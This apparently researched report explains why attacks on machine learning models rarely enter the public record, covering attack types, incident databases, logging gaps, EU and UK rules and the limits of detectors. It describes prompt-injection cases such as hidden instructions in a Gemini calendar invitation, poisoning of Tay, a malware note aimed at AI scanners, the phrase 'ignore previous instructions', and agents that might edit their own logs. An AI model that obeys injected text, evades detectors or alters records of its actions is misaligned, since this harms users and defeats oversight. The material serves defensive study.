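# Why attacks on machine learning models go undetected and unreported

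## Attacks on models and the public record of them

An attack on a machine learning model is a deliberate attempt to change the model's behaviour, copy it, or extract what it learned from its training data. A model is a program that engineers train on examples instead of writing line by line. They collect a large set of examples, such as emails labelled "spam" or "not spam", and a training procedure adjusts a long list of numbers, called weights, until the program's answers fit the examples. The weights determine what the model can do. Spam filters, the face checks in banking apps, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT all work this way.

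Research on attacks on machine learning models is plentiful. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI companies handle reports of security flaws, drew on 359 papers on AI security and safety from just four security conferences between 2020 and 2024. But public reports of real attacks are scarce. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on incident reporting that draws on 23 experts, offers one explanation: attackers prefer phishing, stolen passwords and tampered software components, which are cheaper and more reliable than an attack tailored to a model. Attacks on models may also happen without being recorded. Both explanations can be true, and a count of known cases does not distinguish between them.

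### The main kinds of attack

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Criminals who build fake login pages do this by slightly redrawing a company's logo so that customers still recognise it but an image classifier does not. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept up to date by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes such a case from December 2022. The pages got past the model used to detect copied logos, but other parts of the same security product caught them.

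In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in text that a language model will read, and the model follows them instead of its user's or operator's instructions. Researchers at the security company SafeBreach did this to Google's Gemini assistant by hiding instructions in the event title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming appointments, the title became part of the conversation, and a later reply such as "Thanks" triggered the instructions. In the demonstration, Gemini deleted calendar entries and operated windows, lights and a boiler in a connected home.

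In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with a model's training data so that the model misbehaves. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and a group of users fed it racist and offensive language, partly through a command that made it repeat whatever they typed. Tay then used the same language, unprompted, in conversations with other people.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For example, a face-recognition lock with a backdoor might work normally but also open for any stranger wearing a particular pair of green glasses. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by altering the weights of a model that other people download.

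Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers to many queries. Researchers have done it to online translation services by submitting sentences and training their own model on the sentences and their translations until it behaved like the original. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and much of it is legitimate, such as when a company makes a smaller version of its own model.

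Membership inference has the narrower aim of finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, and that difference can be enough to identify them. If a model was trained on a cancer clinic's files, an outsider who establishes that a neighbour's file was among them learns that the neighbour was a patient.

In weight theft, an attacker takes a model's stored weights. This usually requires breaking into the systems that hold them, but some models are stored on the customer's own device. The security firm Skyld recovered several models from the Google Photos app for Android. Some were unencrypted, and the researchers captured others after the app had decrypted them for use.

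*Towards More Practical Threat Models* (2023), a survey of 271 people who work with AI, lists the six attacks most studied by academics as poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing, membership inference and property inference. Property inference is an attempt to learn general facts about the training data, such as the proportion of women in it. The list does not include prompt injection, which is now one of the most familiar attacks.

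### Break-ins, misuse and accidents

Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, use "model" for only the trained numbers and "AI system" for the whole arrangement, including sensors, hardware and the software that prepares the inputs. An intruder can do a great deal of damage to the system without fooling, corrupting or copying the model. For example, in a campaign that its discoverers called ShadowRay, attackers took over computers running Ray, a framework for large AI workloads, because its interface for submitting jobs required no password. They used the machines for at least seven months. In another scheme, thieves used stolen cloud passwords to run language models at the account holders' expense, which could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. Weight theft is a borderline case, because the break-in is conventional but the thieves take the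 model itself.

Crimes that people commit with a model are also separate from attacks on models. LAMEHUG, malware that Ukrainian authorities reported in July 2025, uses a language model to write the commands it runs on infected computers. The model works as designed, and the attack is on the infected computers.

AI systems also cause harm without an attacker. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, mention a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that caused a sudden market crash, and a face-recognition system that contributed to a wrongful arrest. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders.

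Even within security, definitions differ over whether an incident must cause harm. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for reporting AI security incidents. Under its definition, an event qualifies only if it affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and also leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A backdoor that nobody has yet triggered would not qualify, but it is still a model-level compromise, meaning a successful attack on a model whether or not it has harmed anyone.

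MITRE includes a wider range of incidents. In one from July 2025, an intruder altered an extension for Amazon's AI coding assistant, adding instructions to wipe users' files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the extension, but a syntax error kept the malicious code from running, and no customer lost anything. Careful cataloguers could therefore disagree about whether to count it.

### What the databases count

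Bieringer and colleagues compare nine collections of AI incidents and give the number of entries in each as of July 2026. The largest is a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. One of the smallest is a set of 32 incidents that Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues assembled for *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024).

| Collection | Entries | Where the entries come from |
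|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | over 16,600 | media, research papers |
| Huntr | over 2,300 | submissions by registered users |
| AI Risk Database | over 2,000 | submissions by registered users |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | over 1,500 | media, research papers |
| AI Incident Database | over 1,500 | media, research papers |
| Political Deepfakes Incidents Database | 200 | media |
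| Language Model Vulnerabilities and Exposures | 136 | media, research papers, submissions |
| Grosse and colleagues | 32 | anonymous reports |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | media, research papers |

The big collections are big mostly because they cover things other than attacks on models, so the middle column does not show that one attack in five hundred makes it from the top row to the bottom. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* notes that the AI Incident Database includes discrimination and misinformation. Musser and colleagues found that the database dealt mainly with failures and misuse, and that deliberate manipulation of models was a minor part of it.

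The rows of the table also count different things. Krawczyk and colleagues cite figures showing that the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports about 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, so counting reports instead of incidents would roughly quadruple the total. They found only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on AVID's public website, while the table lists more than 1,500. Huntr collects software flaws, and each flaw gets one entry whether nobody exploited it or a hundred attackers did.

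An entry in the OECD monitor does not have to record an event. OECD's *AI Adoption Drives Surge in Cloud Security Attacks, Report Finds* (2025) covers news stories about a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks. A note beside one story justifies the label "AI incident" by stating that the survey's statistics and examples show real harm. A note beside another story on the same survey states that the article describes no specific event.

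The 31 in the last row is out of date. MITRE's data file for July 2026 contains 68 case studies. Part of the growth is recent, since MITRE has moved to monthly releases and added more than 20 cases in one project. Most of the case studies are demonstrations by researchers, like the calendar invitation, rather than attacks by criminals or spies. MITRE labels these demonstrations "Exercise" and the rest "Incident". Of the 52 case studies added since March 2023, 39 are exercises and 13 are incidents.

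The thirteen shrink further on inspection. Six are attacks on a model in the sense defined above:

- the altered logos on fake login pages;
- a man who got past an automated identity check by wearing the same wig in a forged driving licence and in his selfie, and who collected at least $3.4 million in California unemployment benefits;
- ProKYC, a tool on sale to criminals that produces fake identity documents and selfie videos to defeat face checks;
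- a malware sample with a message telling AI-based virus scanners to report that they had found nothing, which did not work on the models that researchers tried;
- the extraction of abilities from Anthropic's model Claude by three Chinese AI companies, through about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries;
- a group known as Storm-2139, which supplied tools for getting round the safeguards on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service.

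Another six are break-ins to ordinary software or crimes that use a model as a tool, including ShadowRay and LAMEHUG. The Amazon case is a mixture, a software break-in meant to give an AI agent new instructions. After more than three years of additions, a catalogue devoted to attacks on AI therefore contains about half a dozen real attacks on models. It includes only what MITRE chose to write up, and MITRE does not present it as a census.

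A collection's sources matter as much as its definitions. Six of the nine collections draw on media articles, and Bieringer and colleagues note that most do not rely on first-hand reports from the organisations concerned. Journalists can write about what happens in public and what people tell them. Tay's abuse was public on Twitter, but if a competitor quietly copies a company's fraud detector, the incident won't appear in a media-based collection unless the company discloses it.

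### Asking the victims

Grosse and colleagues bypassed the media and compiled 32 incidents, some from earlier reports and some newly collected. Theirs is the only collection in the table built on anonymous reports. They complained that published cases left out crucial facts about the company and its use of AI, without which nobody could study the attackers' motives or work out how to prevent a repeat.

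For each incident, they looked at the attacker's target and goal, the causes, and what might have helped. Many of the incidents happened because organisations neglected known good practice in security and privacy technology. For direct attacks on the AI, they concluded that access control may offer some protection, but they found little scientific work on what good practice would be. The neglect of known good practice fits the view that attackers take the easiest route, because they don't need an elaborate attack on a model when the organisation's basic security is weak.

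The collection shows that unpublished cases exist, as did *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), an earlier survey of 139 practitioners that found evasion and poisoning in practice. The collection cannot show how common such cases are, because not all 32 of its cases are attacks on models and nobody knows how many organisations kept a case to themselves. Anonymity probably made some people willing to talk, but it also stops outsiders from checking their accounts or noticing that the same event appears in another database.

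An early explanation of why companies might not report attacks on their models came from a July 2022 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a Stanford programme on technology policy. Musser and colleagues wrote up the conclusions of the participants, who came from industry, universities, law and government. Most knowledge of weaknesses in AI came from academic work, security companies, and firms testing their own systems. No one kept a systematic list of which models and datasets were in use and which weaknesses they had. Many security teams lacked the machine learning expertise needed to detect some attacks. Organisations might therefore lack the capability, "and perhaps the incentive", to identify and disclose attacks. Those that did notice something rarely shared it, and they had no specialised, trusted forum where they could do so in confidence.

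This was the judgement of a group of experts, who qualified it with "perhaps" and did not base it on measurement. It is useful because it separates two failures that can both produce a low count. Companies that cannot detect attacks need better tools and people, while those that detect attacks but do not disclose them need a reason to do so.

### From an attack to the public record

Several things had to go right for the altered-logo attack to enter the public record. The fake pages passed through a commercial detector that logged them, and the logs still existed when someone wanted to read them. Other components of the product had flagged the pages as phishing, and researchers from the Norton Research Group recognised the odd logos as deliberate attempts to fool the image model. The case then appeared in a research paper, and MITRE added it to the catalogue in September 2025, nearly three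 years after the attack.

An attack on a model must pass six steps to enter the public record. It must leave a trace, and someone must keep that trace. A person or a program must flag the trace for review. Someone must then recognise it as evidence of an attack, though a malfunction or an unusual customer might look much the same. The organisation must disclose the attack, at least to somebody who is free to publish. Finally, the keeper of a database must find the account and decide to include it. If any step fails, the attack is missing from the record, just as if it had never happened. An attack's reporting probability is the chance that it passes all six steps.

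Not every case requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack and why. The attacker is unknown in seven of the thirteen recent MITRE incidents. But attribution does affect whether an attack is recognized. Taken one at a time, many of the 16 million queries to Claude could have come from an ordinary customer, and the case for calling them extraction depends heavily on who was behind the accounts and what they did with the answers. Half of the experts whom Bieringer and colleagues consulted wanted a report to record the attacker's intent, and the proposed form asks for it to confirm that the event was a security incident.

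Identifying the attacker also makes disclosure more likely. Once investigators had identified the man with the wigs, federal prosecutors charged him, and the details became public through the courts. Microsoft took legal action over Storm-2139 and published accounts of the group. A company that finds strange queries in its logs but doesn't know who sent them has less to report, and no court case will make the details public.

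## What is logged when a model is used or trained

An ordinary security log records which account signed in, from what network address, at what time, and which file or service it opened. This helps catch intruders, but many attacks on models involve no intrusion. The attacker only has to send the model an input, as any customer does, so the log shows a normal customer making a normal request. It leaves out the evidence of the attack, such as the input itself, the version of the model that processed it, the output, or a training file that changed the model months earlier.

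In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) catalogued the traces that an AI system can leave, from planning documents to chat histories, so that criminal investigators would know where to look. They found none that would require a new technique to obtain, since AI systems are programs and leave files in the same places as other programs, but interpreting the traces is harder. The catalogue comes mostly from research literature, so it lists traces that a company might have, and a given company may have kept very few of them.

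### What an investigator would need

| Attack | What an investigator needs | What an ordinary security log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | the exact input, the model version, the output | account, address and time of the request |
| Prompt injection | all the text the model read, and the actions that followed | actions under the user's own account |
| Poisoning | the training file, its source and date, copies of the model from before and after | access to the company's own data store, but no changes to outside websites |
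| Backdoor | the altered weights or training file, and an input with the trigger | changes to files on the company's own systems |
| Model extraction | queries and answers, linked across accounts | accounts, times, volumes, payments |
| Membership inference | the queries and the confidence scores in the answers | account, address and time of each query |
| Weight theft | access to the stored weights, outgoing transfers | much of the same |

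A log needs to keep the exact input file to capture an evasion attack, because the attacker may have changed only a few pixels, and a screenshot or compressed copy can lose the changes that fooled the model. For prompt injection, the log needs more than the user's question, because the attacker's instructions came from another source, such as an email or a web page.

Ordinary logs are most useful for detecting weight theft, which usually begins with a conventional break-in. They also help with extraction, which takes many queries. Usage records can supply counts like those Anthropic gave of the accounts and queries used against Claude. Logs help least with evasion and prompt injection, where one request can be enough. They therefore provide the best evidence of attacks that resemble other computer crime, and a public record that depends on such evidence will underrepresent other attacks.

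### A classifier inside a product

A spam filter or virus scanner judges one item at a time, and a minimal log records each verdict and its time. The company that runs the filter has a reason to keep blocked items, since staff may need to release a harmless email blocked by mistake. It has less reason to keep the items that got through, which include every successful evasion. A company that stores only blocked items therefore deletes the evidence of those evasions. The altered-logo pages were an exception, because other components had flagged them.

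An investigator who has the input also needs a copy of the model that processed it. Companies retrain their classifiers, and a newer version may handle the old input correctly, so testing it doesn't show what the earlier version did. Staeves and colleagues point out that engineers may also compress a model or rewrite parts of the system before release. The copy in the development team's archive can then behave differently from the one customers used. If the classifier runs on a phone or in a camera, the company may have no inputs unless the device sends them back.

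### A language model reached through a provider

When a firm builds a service on another company's language model, each company holds part of the evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigations by what the investigator can access. White-box access includes the model's weights and training data. Grey-box access includes the logs, prompts and connected documents, but not the model. Black-box access is limited to inputs and outputs.

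An invented case illustrates how investigators' conclusions depend on the records they have. A financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider examines the data used to fine-tune it (the extra training that adapts a model to a task) and traces the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm compares its prompts, documents and tool records and finds that the suspicious document in its own store does not reproduce the behaviour, which supports a conclusion of medium confidence. A regulator who has only the outputs can show that the assistant behaved badly, but not whether the cause was a poisoned model or a malicious input. Because the case is invented, it does not measure how often real investigations fail in this way.

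Providers can update a model without telling anyone, and they also retire old versions, so the version that caused a harm may be gone by the time a regulator investigates. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that links an answer to the exact model, settings and documents used to produce it. Without such a record, an outside investigator has to assume that the model under test is the one that caused the harm. A language model's output is also usually partly random, so an attack that worked the first time may fail when the investigator repeats the same input.

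Providers often keep usage and billing records longer than the conversations themselves. Staeves and colleagues note that unusual patterns in these records can be an early sign of misuse, and that the records may be the only evidence available when investigators cannot access the model. They can show that an account sent 3,000 requests on a Tuesday, but not what the requests contained.

### An open-weight model on the user's own machine

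When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machine, where no provider sees the inputs or outputs. Any evidence of an attack is on that machine, in chat histories, temporary files, settings and the operating system's records of which programs ran. A company might copy these to a central store, but a private user probably won't. The developer learns of an attack only if the user reports it.

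If a user suspects that a model has a backdoor, the downloaded file is the most important evidence. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes when anyone alters the file, can show whether the download matches what the developer published, but not whether someone had already poisoned the developer's version.

Open weights also reduce the evidence of attacks on other systems. An attacker can download a similar model and test thousands of altered images or prompts in private. The victim's log then contains only the finished input, not the failed attempts that might have looked suspicious.

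### An agent with memory and tools

An AI agent is a language model system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Many agents also have a memory, which stores notes that later tasks can use. An investigator may be able to reconstruct an attack on a classifier from one input and one output, but needs the whole sequence of steps for an attack on an agent. Pustozerova and colleagues list seventeen elements that a report on a compromised agent should contain, and somebody has to record them beforehand.

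| Subject | Records to keep |
|---|---|
| What the agent read and did | all messages between agent and user; the text of its reasoning; the source and version of outside data, or the data itself; everything it read and changed; the autonomy its design allowed; the autonomy it had during the incident |
| What it was able to do | the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts; the tools available, with versions; the tools it used, with the instructions sent and the responses; actions on the operating system; the identity it acted under; the chain of people or agents that delegated the task; the tokens that proved its identity to other services |
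| How its parts worked together | the planned arrangement of agents; the arrangement that actually ran; the coordination protocols; all messages between agents |

Several of these records come in pairs, one describing the system's design and one describing what happened. For example, an agent might have ten tools available and use two. From the design documents alone, an investigator can't distinguish a faulty tool from a working tool that the agent misused because of an injected instruction. The delegation chain matters because an agent often acts with its user's permissions, so its actions would appear in an ordinary log as the user's.

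The context, which is all the text the model can draw on at a given step, is the hardest item to preserve. Software assembles it from the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the agent's memory and tool outputs, and it usually disappears when the request ends unless someone logs it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of AI evidence by how quickly they disappear, and they place the context second, after the working memory of the chips that run the model.

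The original sources can also change. In the calendar attack on Gemini, an attacker could rename the event afterwards. A web page can contain hidden instructions for ten minutes and then return to harmless text. The log might show that the agent read the page and then opened the windows, but anyone who visited the page later would not find the instructions. For this reason, Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to store the full context in a tamper-proof format. They also want a complete copy of any memory that the agent can change.

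The model's weights and training data are the evidence that lasts longest. They usually stay with the developer, so the organisation that first noticed the attack often cannot get them.

Recommendations for logging go beyond what current systems provide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes guidance for developers to log even the plans that an agent considered and rejected. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, warn that existing memory systems for agents may not support an investigation, and that companies deploying AI may be unable to monitor some of the context that users provide. Pustozerova and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how much activity before and after an incident a log needs to cover.

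### Storage costs and privacy

Suppose an image classifier receives 10 million requests a day and the average image takes up 200 kilobytes. Keeping every image requires

10,000,000 × 200 kilobytes = 2 terabytes a day,

or about 366 terabytes over six months. If the company deletes images after six months, the total levels off there, though a backup copy would double it. A large company can afford this, but it would be paying to store images that almost nobody will ever look at.

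Text takes much less space than images. Ten million prompts a day, at 4 kilobytes or roughly 700 words each, add up to 40 gigabytes a day and about 7 terabytes in six months. Storage costs are therefore a plausible reason for not keeping images, but a weak one for not keeping prompts. Agents can also need a lot of storage, because the model may process a large context at every step. If the context is 400 kilobytes and a task has 50 steps, storing complete copies takes 20 megabytes per task, or 20 terabytes a day for a million tasks. Storing only the changes between steps would save much of that space. Pustozerova and colleagues list making logs smaller while keeping them tamper-resistant as an open research problem.

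A company could instead keep a random 1% of its images, which would reduce the six-month total to less than 4 terabytes. The chance of keeping at least one of an attacker's *n* images is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% for one image, about 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000. The sample would capture part of an extraction campaign, but it would usually miss an attacker who only needs to get one picture past the filter.

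Privacy law gives companies another reason to keep less data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and must not keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. People put medical problems, legal disputes and business secrets into prompts. A company can justify keeping some of this material for security, but it must be able to defend how much it keeps and for how long. Replacing names with codes doesn't fully solve the problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on identifying people in data treated this way.

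Some language model providers also offer business customers zero-retention terms, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after processing them. The details vary by provider and product, and often include exceptions for legal obligations or suspected abuse. Hospitals and law firms have good reason to want these terms, because a provider can't leak conversations it hasn't kept. But the provider also keeps no copy of an attack made in those conversations. Unless the customer keeps its own log, little evidence may remain beyond usage and billing records.

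### What European rules and standards require

The EU AI Act will require logs for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields concerned. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor it once it is in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and paragraph 6 of the European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

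None of these duties applies yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a European Union amendment, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also requires the European Commission to specify by August 2027 where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection. In those cases the Commission may limit certain requirements for AI in products, including those in Articles 12 and 19.

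Even when the duties apply, a company could comply and still lack evidence of an attack. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. These logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the people who verified the result, and the input data "for which the search has led to a match". A company must therefore log the image of someone whose make-up or glasses trick the system into matching the wrong person, but the rule does not require it to keep the image if the disguise prevents any match. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act names no specific fields for agents' tool use, changes to memory or delegation.

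The six-month minimum covers only logs under the company's control, and data-protection law can override it. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so some companies will have to keep logs for longer. But a slow attack can last longer than six months. Suppose an attacker adds one harmless-looking note to an agent's memory each month from January, and the notes together change the agent's behaviour in September. By then, a company that deletes logs after six months has lost the records for January and February, including the start of the attack. Poisoned training data can take even longer to cause visible harm, since months may pass between collecting the data, training the model and releasing it. The Act's logging articles do not require anyone to keep the training files.

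The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. It requires developers who follow it to document how they obtained any public training data and where it came from, because poisoning will probably be discovered after training, "if at all". It recommends recording at least the web address of each page and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports that a page carried poisoned text for two days in March, the developer can check whether it collected the page on those days. The code also recommends that developers log changes to the standing instructions they give a model.

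For models in use, the code states that operators shall log "system and user actions" to support investigations. It does not specify whether that includes complete inputs and outputs, and it sets no minimum period for keeping the logs. ETSI, a European standards organisation, included the same provisions in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which it adopted as a European Standard in December 2025.

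### Unread logs and altered logs

The UK code and the ETSI standard require logging but only recommend reading the logs, so a company can meet every logging requirement without ever looking at what it has stored. Reading the logs is also difficult. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that AI systems produce large volumes of logs and that researchers still lack a standard way to analyse them. Automated detectors can search logs for suspicious entries, but people still have to check the alerts, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that this work grows with the number of systems a company monitors.

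Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The figure covers production incidents of all kinds, so it is not a detection rate for attacks, but it shows that monitors can miss even problems that nobody is trying to hide.

An attacker may also change the log. An agent that can write files might be able to edit the record of its own actions, and so might an attacker who controls the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes several defences. Append-only storage lets software add records but not change old ones. In a hash chain, each record contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old record breaks the chain from that point on. An attacker who controls the whole machine could recalculate the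 chain, so some designs also send fingerprints to an outside ledger.

These methods protect a record only once it exists, so if a compromised agent writes a false entry, the chain preserves it. It is safer to record the agent's inputs and outputs with separate software that the agent cannot control. Pustozerova and colleagues also expect that attackers who know which details go into incident reports will design attacks that leave those details unchanged.

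Thorough logs are also a security risk, because a complete agent log may contain personal data, confidential documents and details of the agent's access rights, which makes it attractive to thieves. A company worried about a break-in therefore has security reasons to keep less log data as well as reasons to keep more.

### Tracing an output back to training data

In 2022 Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago published a method for tracing a model's bad output back to the poisoned training data that caused it. The method groups the training examples by their effect on the model's weights, then tests, without a full retraining, whether the attack depends on a given group. If it doesn't, the method rules out that group and divides the remainder again, until only the suspected poison is left. In tests on image and malware classifiers, more than 98% of the examples it singled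 out were poisoned, and it found about 97% of the poisoned ones.

The method requires the input that set off the misbehaviour and the complete training data, which many companies lack. It also requires that someone has already noticed the attack, because otherwise nobody has a bad output to trace.

Tracing outputs to training data is harder for language models because of their size. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. It searches trillions of words and word fragments within seconds. It works on the institute's own models, whose training data is public. A match shows that the model could have been trained on the passage, but not that the passage caused the answer. A poisoned example can also change a model's behaviour without any of its wording appearing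 in the output.

Other techniques estimate how the model would have behaved without a particular training example. Retraining a large model for every example is impractical, so researchers use approximations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that the results for large models depend on assumptions and are difficult for outsiders to reproduce, and that investigators should treat them as indications rather than proof. Searching the data directly is also difficult. Staeves and colleagues consider large training sets impossible to inspect by hand and automated searches for anomalies too unreliable to use in an investigation.

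Poor documentation adds to the problem. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, found that the usual standards for describing models and datasets leave out security, and that developers often don't follow them. In one study that Appel reviews, fewer than half of the models had a model card, the standard summary of how a model was made and what it is for, and fewer than a fifth of those cards had anything in the section on risks and limitations. Even a developer who follows the UK code and records every web address and date may not have kept the pages. If a page that wasn't kept has since changed or gone offline, the developer can no longer check whether it contained poisoned data.

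## Why manipulated inputs are hard to detect

A company that logs every prompt and image still has to find the few malicious ones among millions of ordinary ones. Nobody can read them all, so companies rely on detectors, which flag suspicious items for software to block or a person to check. If a detector misses an attack that does no visible harm, the evidence stays in the log, but nobody has a reason to look for it.

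### What a detector compares an input with

Most detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. They differ in what they compare the input with.

The simplest way to detect a manipulated input is to compare it with a list of known attacks, as antivirus programs have long done with files. Analysts find a malicious file, pick out a sequence of bytes that identifies it (a signature), and send the signature to every customer. The equivalent for prompt injection is a set of text patterns that match phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tests additions to a filter built from 26 such patterns.

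Signatures work when attackers reuse their material, but attackers can easily vary it. If 20 words in an instruction each have three interchangeable forms, the instruction has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions. A 224 by 224 pixel image contains 150,528 colour values, and moving each value one step up, one step down or not at all gives 3 to the power of 150,528 versions that look the same to a person. Most of them won't fool the model, but the attacker needs only one that does, and a signature for that one won't match the next. Malware authors vary their files too, but their programs still have to do something harmful, which antivirus software can watch for. An injected instruction can be an ordinary sentence that is malicious only because it came from a web page and not from the user.

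Many detectors are models themselves. Developers train a small classifier on harmless prompts and known injections, and it learns features that the injections share. It can recognise injections worded differently from those in its training data, but it may fail on unfamiliar kinds of input.

Anomaly detectors don't need examples of attacks. They compare an input with normal data, for instance by using a language model to measure how improbable a text is, and flag whatever is unusual. They therefore miss attacks that resemble normal inputs and flag harmless inputs that are unusual.

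Other detectors test how a model reacts to the input. DataSentinel, for example, gives a language model a small task, such as repeating a secret word, together with the suspicious text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it from the task.

Every detection method requires someone to choose a threshold. A low threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for the classifiers that block dangerous requests to its model Claude Fable 5 than it did for earlier models, accepting that they would block more harmless prompts. Measuring the false positive rate accurately also takes a lot of harmless data. *PVDetector* (2026) uses a sample of 100 harmless queries to set thresholds so that at most 1% trigger an alert. A threshold that actually flags 3% of harmless queries would pass that check about one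 time in five.

### Detecting altered images is nearly as hard as classifying them

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting manipulated pictures is closely linked to classifying them correctly. Researchers had turned to detection partly because they had struggled to build image classifiers that give the right answer on such pictures, and detection seemed easier.

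The proof needs a way to measure the distance between two images, such as the largest change to any pixel. A classifier is robust at distance *e* on a given image if it correctly labels that image and every altered version within *e*. A detector can also reject an image. It is robust at distance *e* if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within *e*, either gives the correct label or rejects it. It may not reject the original, because otherwise a detector that rejected every image would count as robust.

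Suppose someone has a detector that is robust at distance *e*. Tramèr turns it into a classifier with two steps:

1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If the detector accepts the image, output its label.
2. If the detector rejects the image, search everything within distance *e*/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and output that image's label.

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat by at most *e*/2. If the detector accepts the altered picture, robustness guarantees the label "cat". If the detector rejects it, the search will find an accepted image within *e*/2 of it, because the original picture is one. Any image the search finds is within *e*/2 of the altered picture, which is within *e*/2 of the original, so it is at most *e* from the original. At that distance the detector correctly labels every image it accepts, so the answer is "cat". The new classifier is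 therefore robust at distance *e*/2.

The same relationship holds for error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at *e*/2 yields a detector robust at *e*. The detector accepts an image only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within *e*/2 of it.

The constructed classifier is too slow to use because it must search an astronomical number of images. But building it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does. A strong result for a detector therefore implies a strong classifier, and researchers can check whether such a classifier is plausible. One published detector had a reported accuracy of 75% on small colour photographs under attacks of up to distance 2.9. That implies a slow classifier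 with 75% accuracy at distance 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and 12 implied classifiers well beyond the state of the art. Most of their developers had tested them only against a fixed set of attacks.

The theorem shows that if no classifier, however slow, can be robust at distance *e*/2, then no detector can be robust at distance *e*. "Robust" here means robust against every possible alteration within the distance, so a detector can fail that standard and still catch most careless attackers. The theorem does not prove that the 12 claims were false, and it allows a detector to cope with changes twice as large as a classifier can. It also doesn't apply to every attack. The proof needs a certain kind of distance, and the usual measure of a sticker placed on an image, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, is not one. Prompt injections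 don't fit easily either, because an attacker can write a whole new passage instead of staying close to a harmless original.

### Tests against attackers who know about the detector

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, published four years before Tramèr's proof, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers. Some methods trained a second neural network to recognise altered images, some checked for unusual statistics, and others blurred or randomised the image. They considered an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows its type but not its exact settings, and one who knows everything about it.

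Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker unaware of the detector. A fully informed attacker could evade all ten. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped noticeably only on simple images.

Two of the methods that used a second network caught at least 98% of the unaware attacker's images of handwritten digits. On colour photographs, they could catch 70% only by also flagging 40% of the harmless images. The informed attacker got past both methods every time, even on the digits, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier.

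Newer defences, built for language models, have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's safeguards). The defences included extra instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks that depend on a secret. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. The researchers used automated attacks that adapted to each defence, and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

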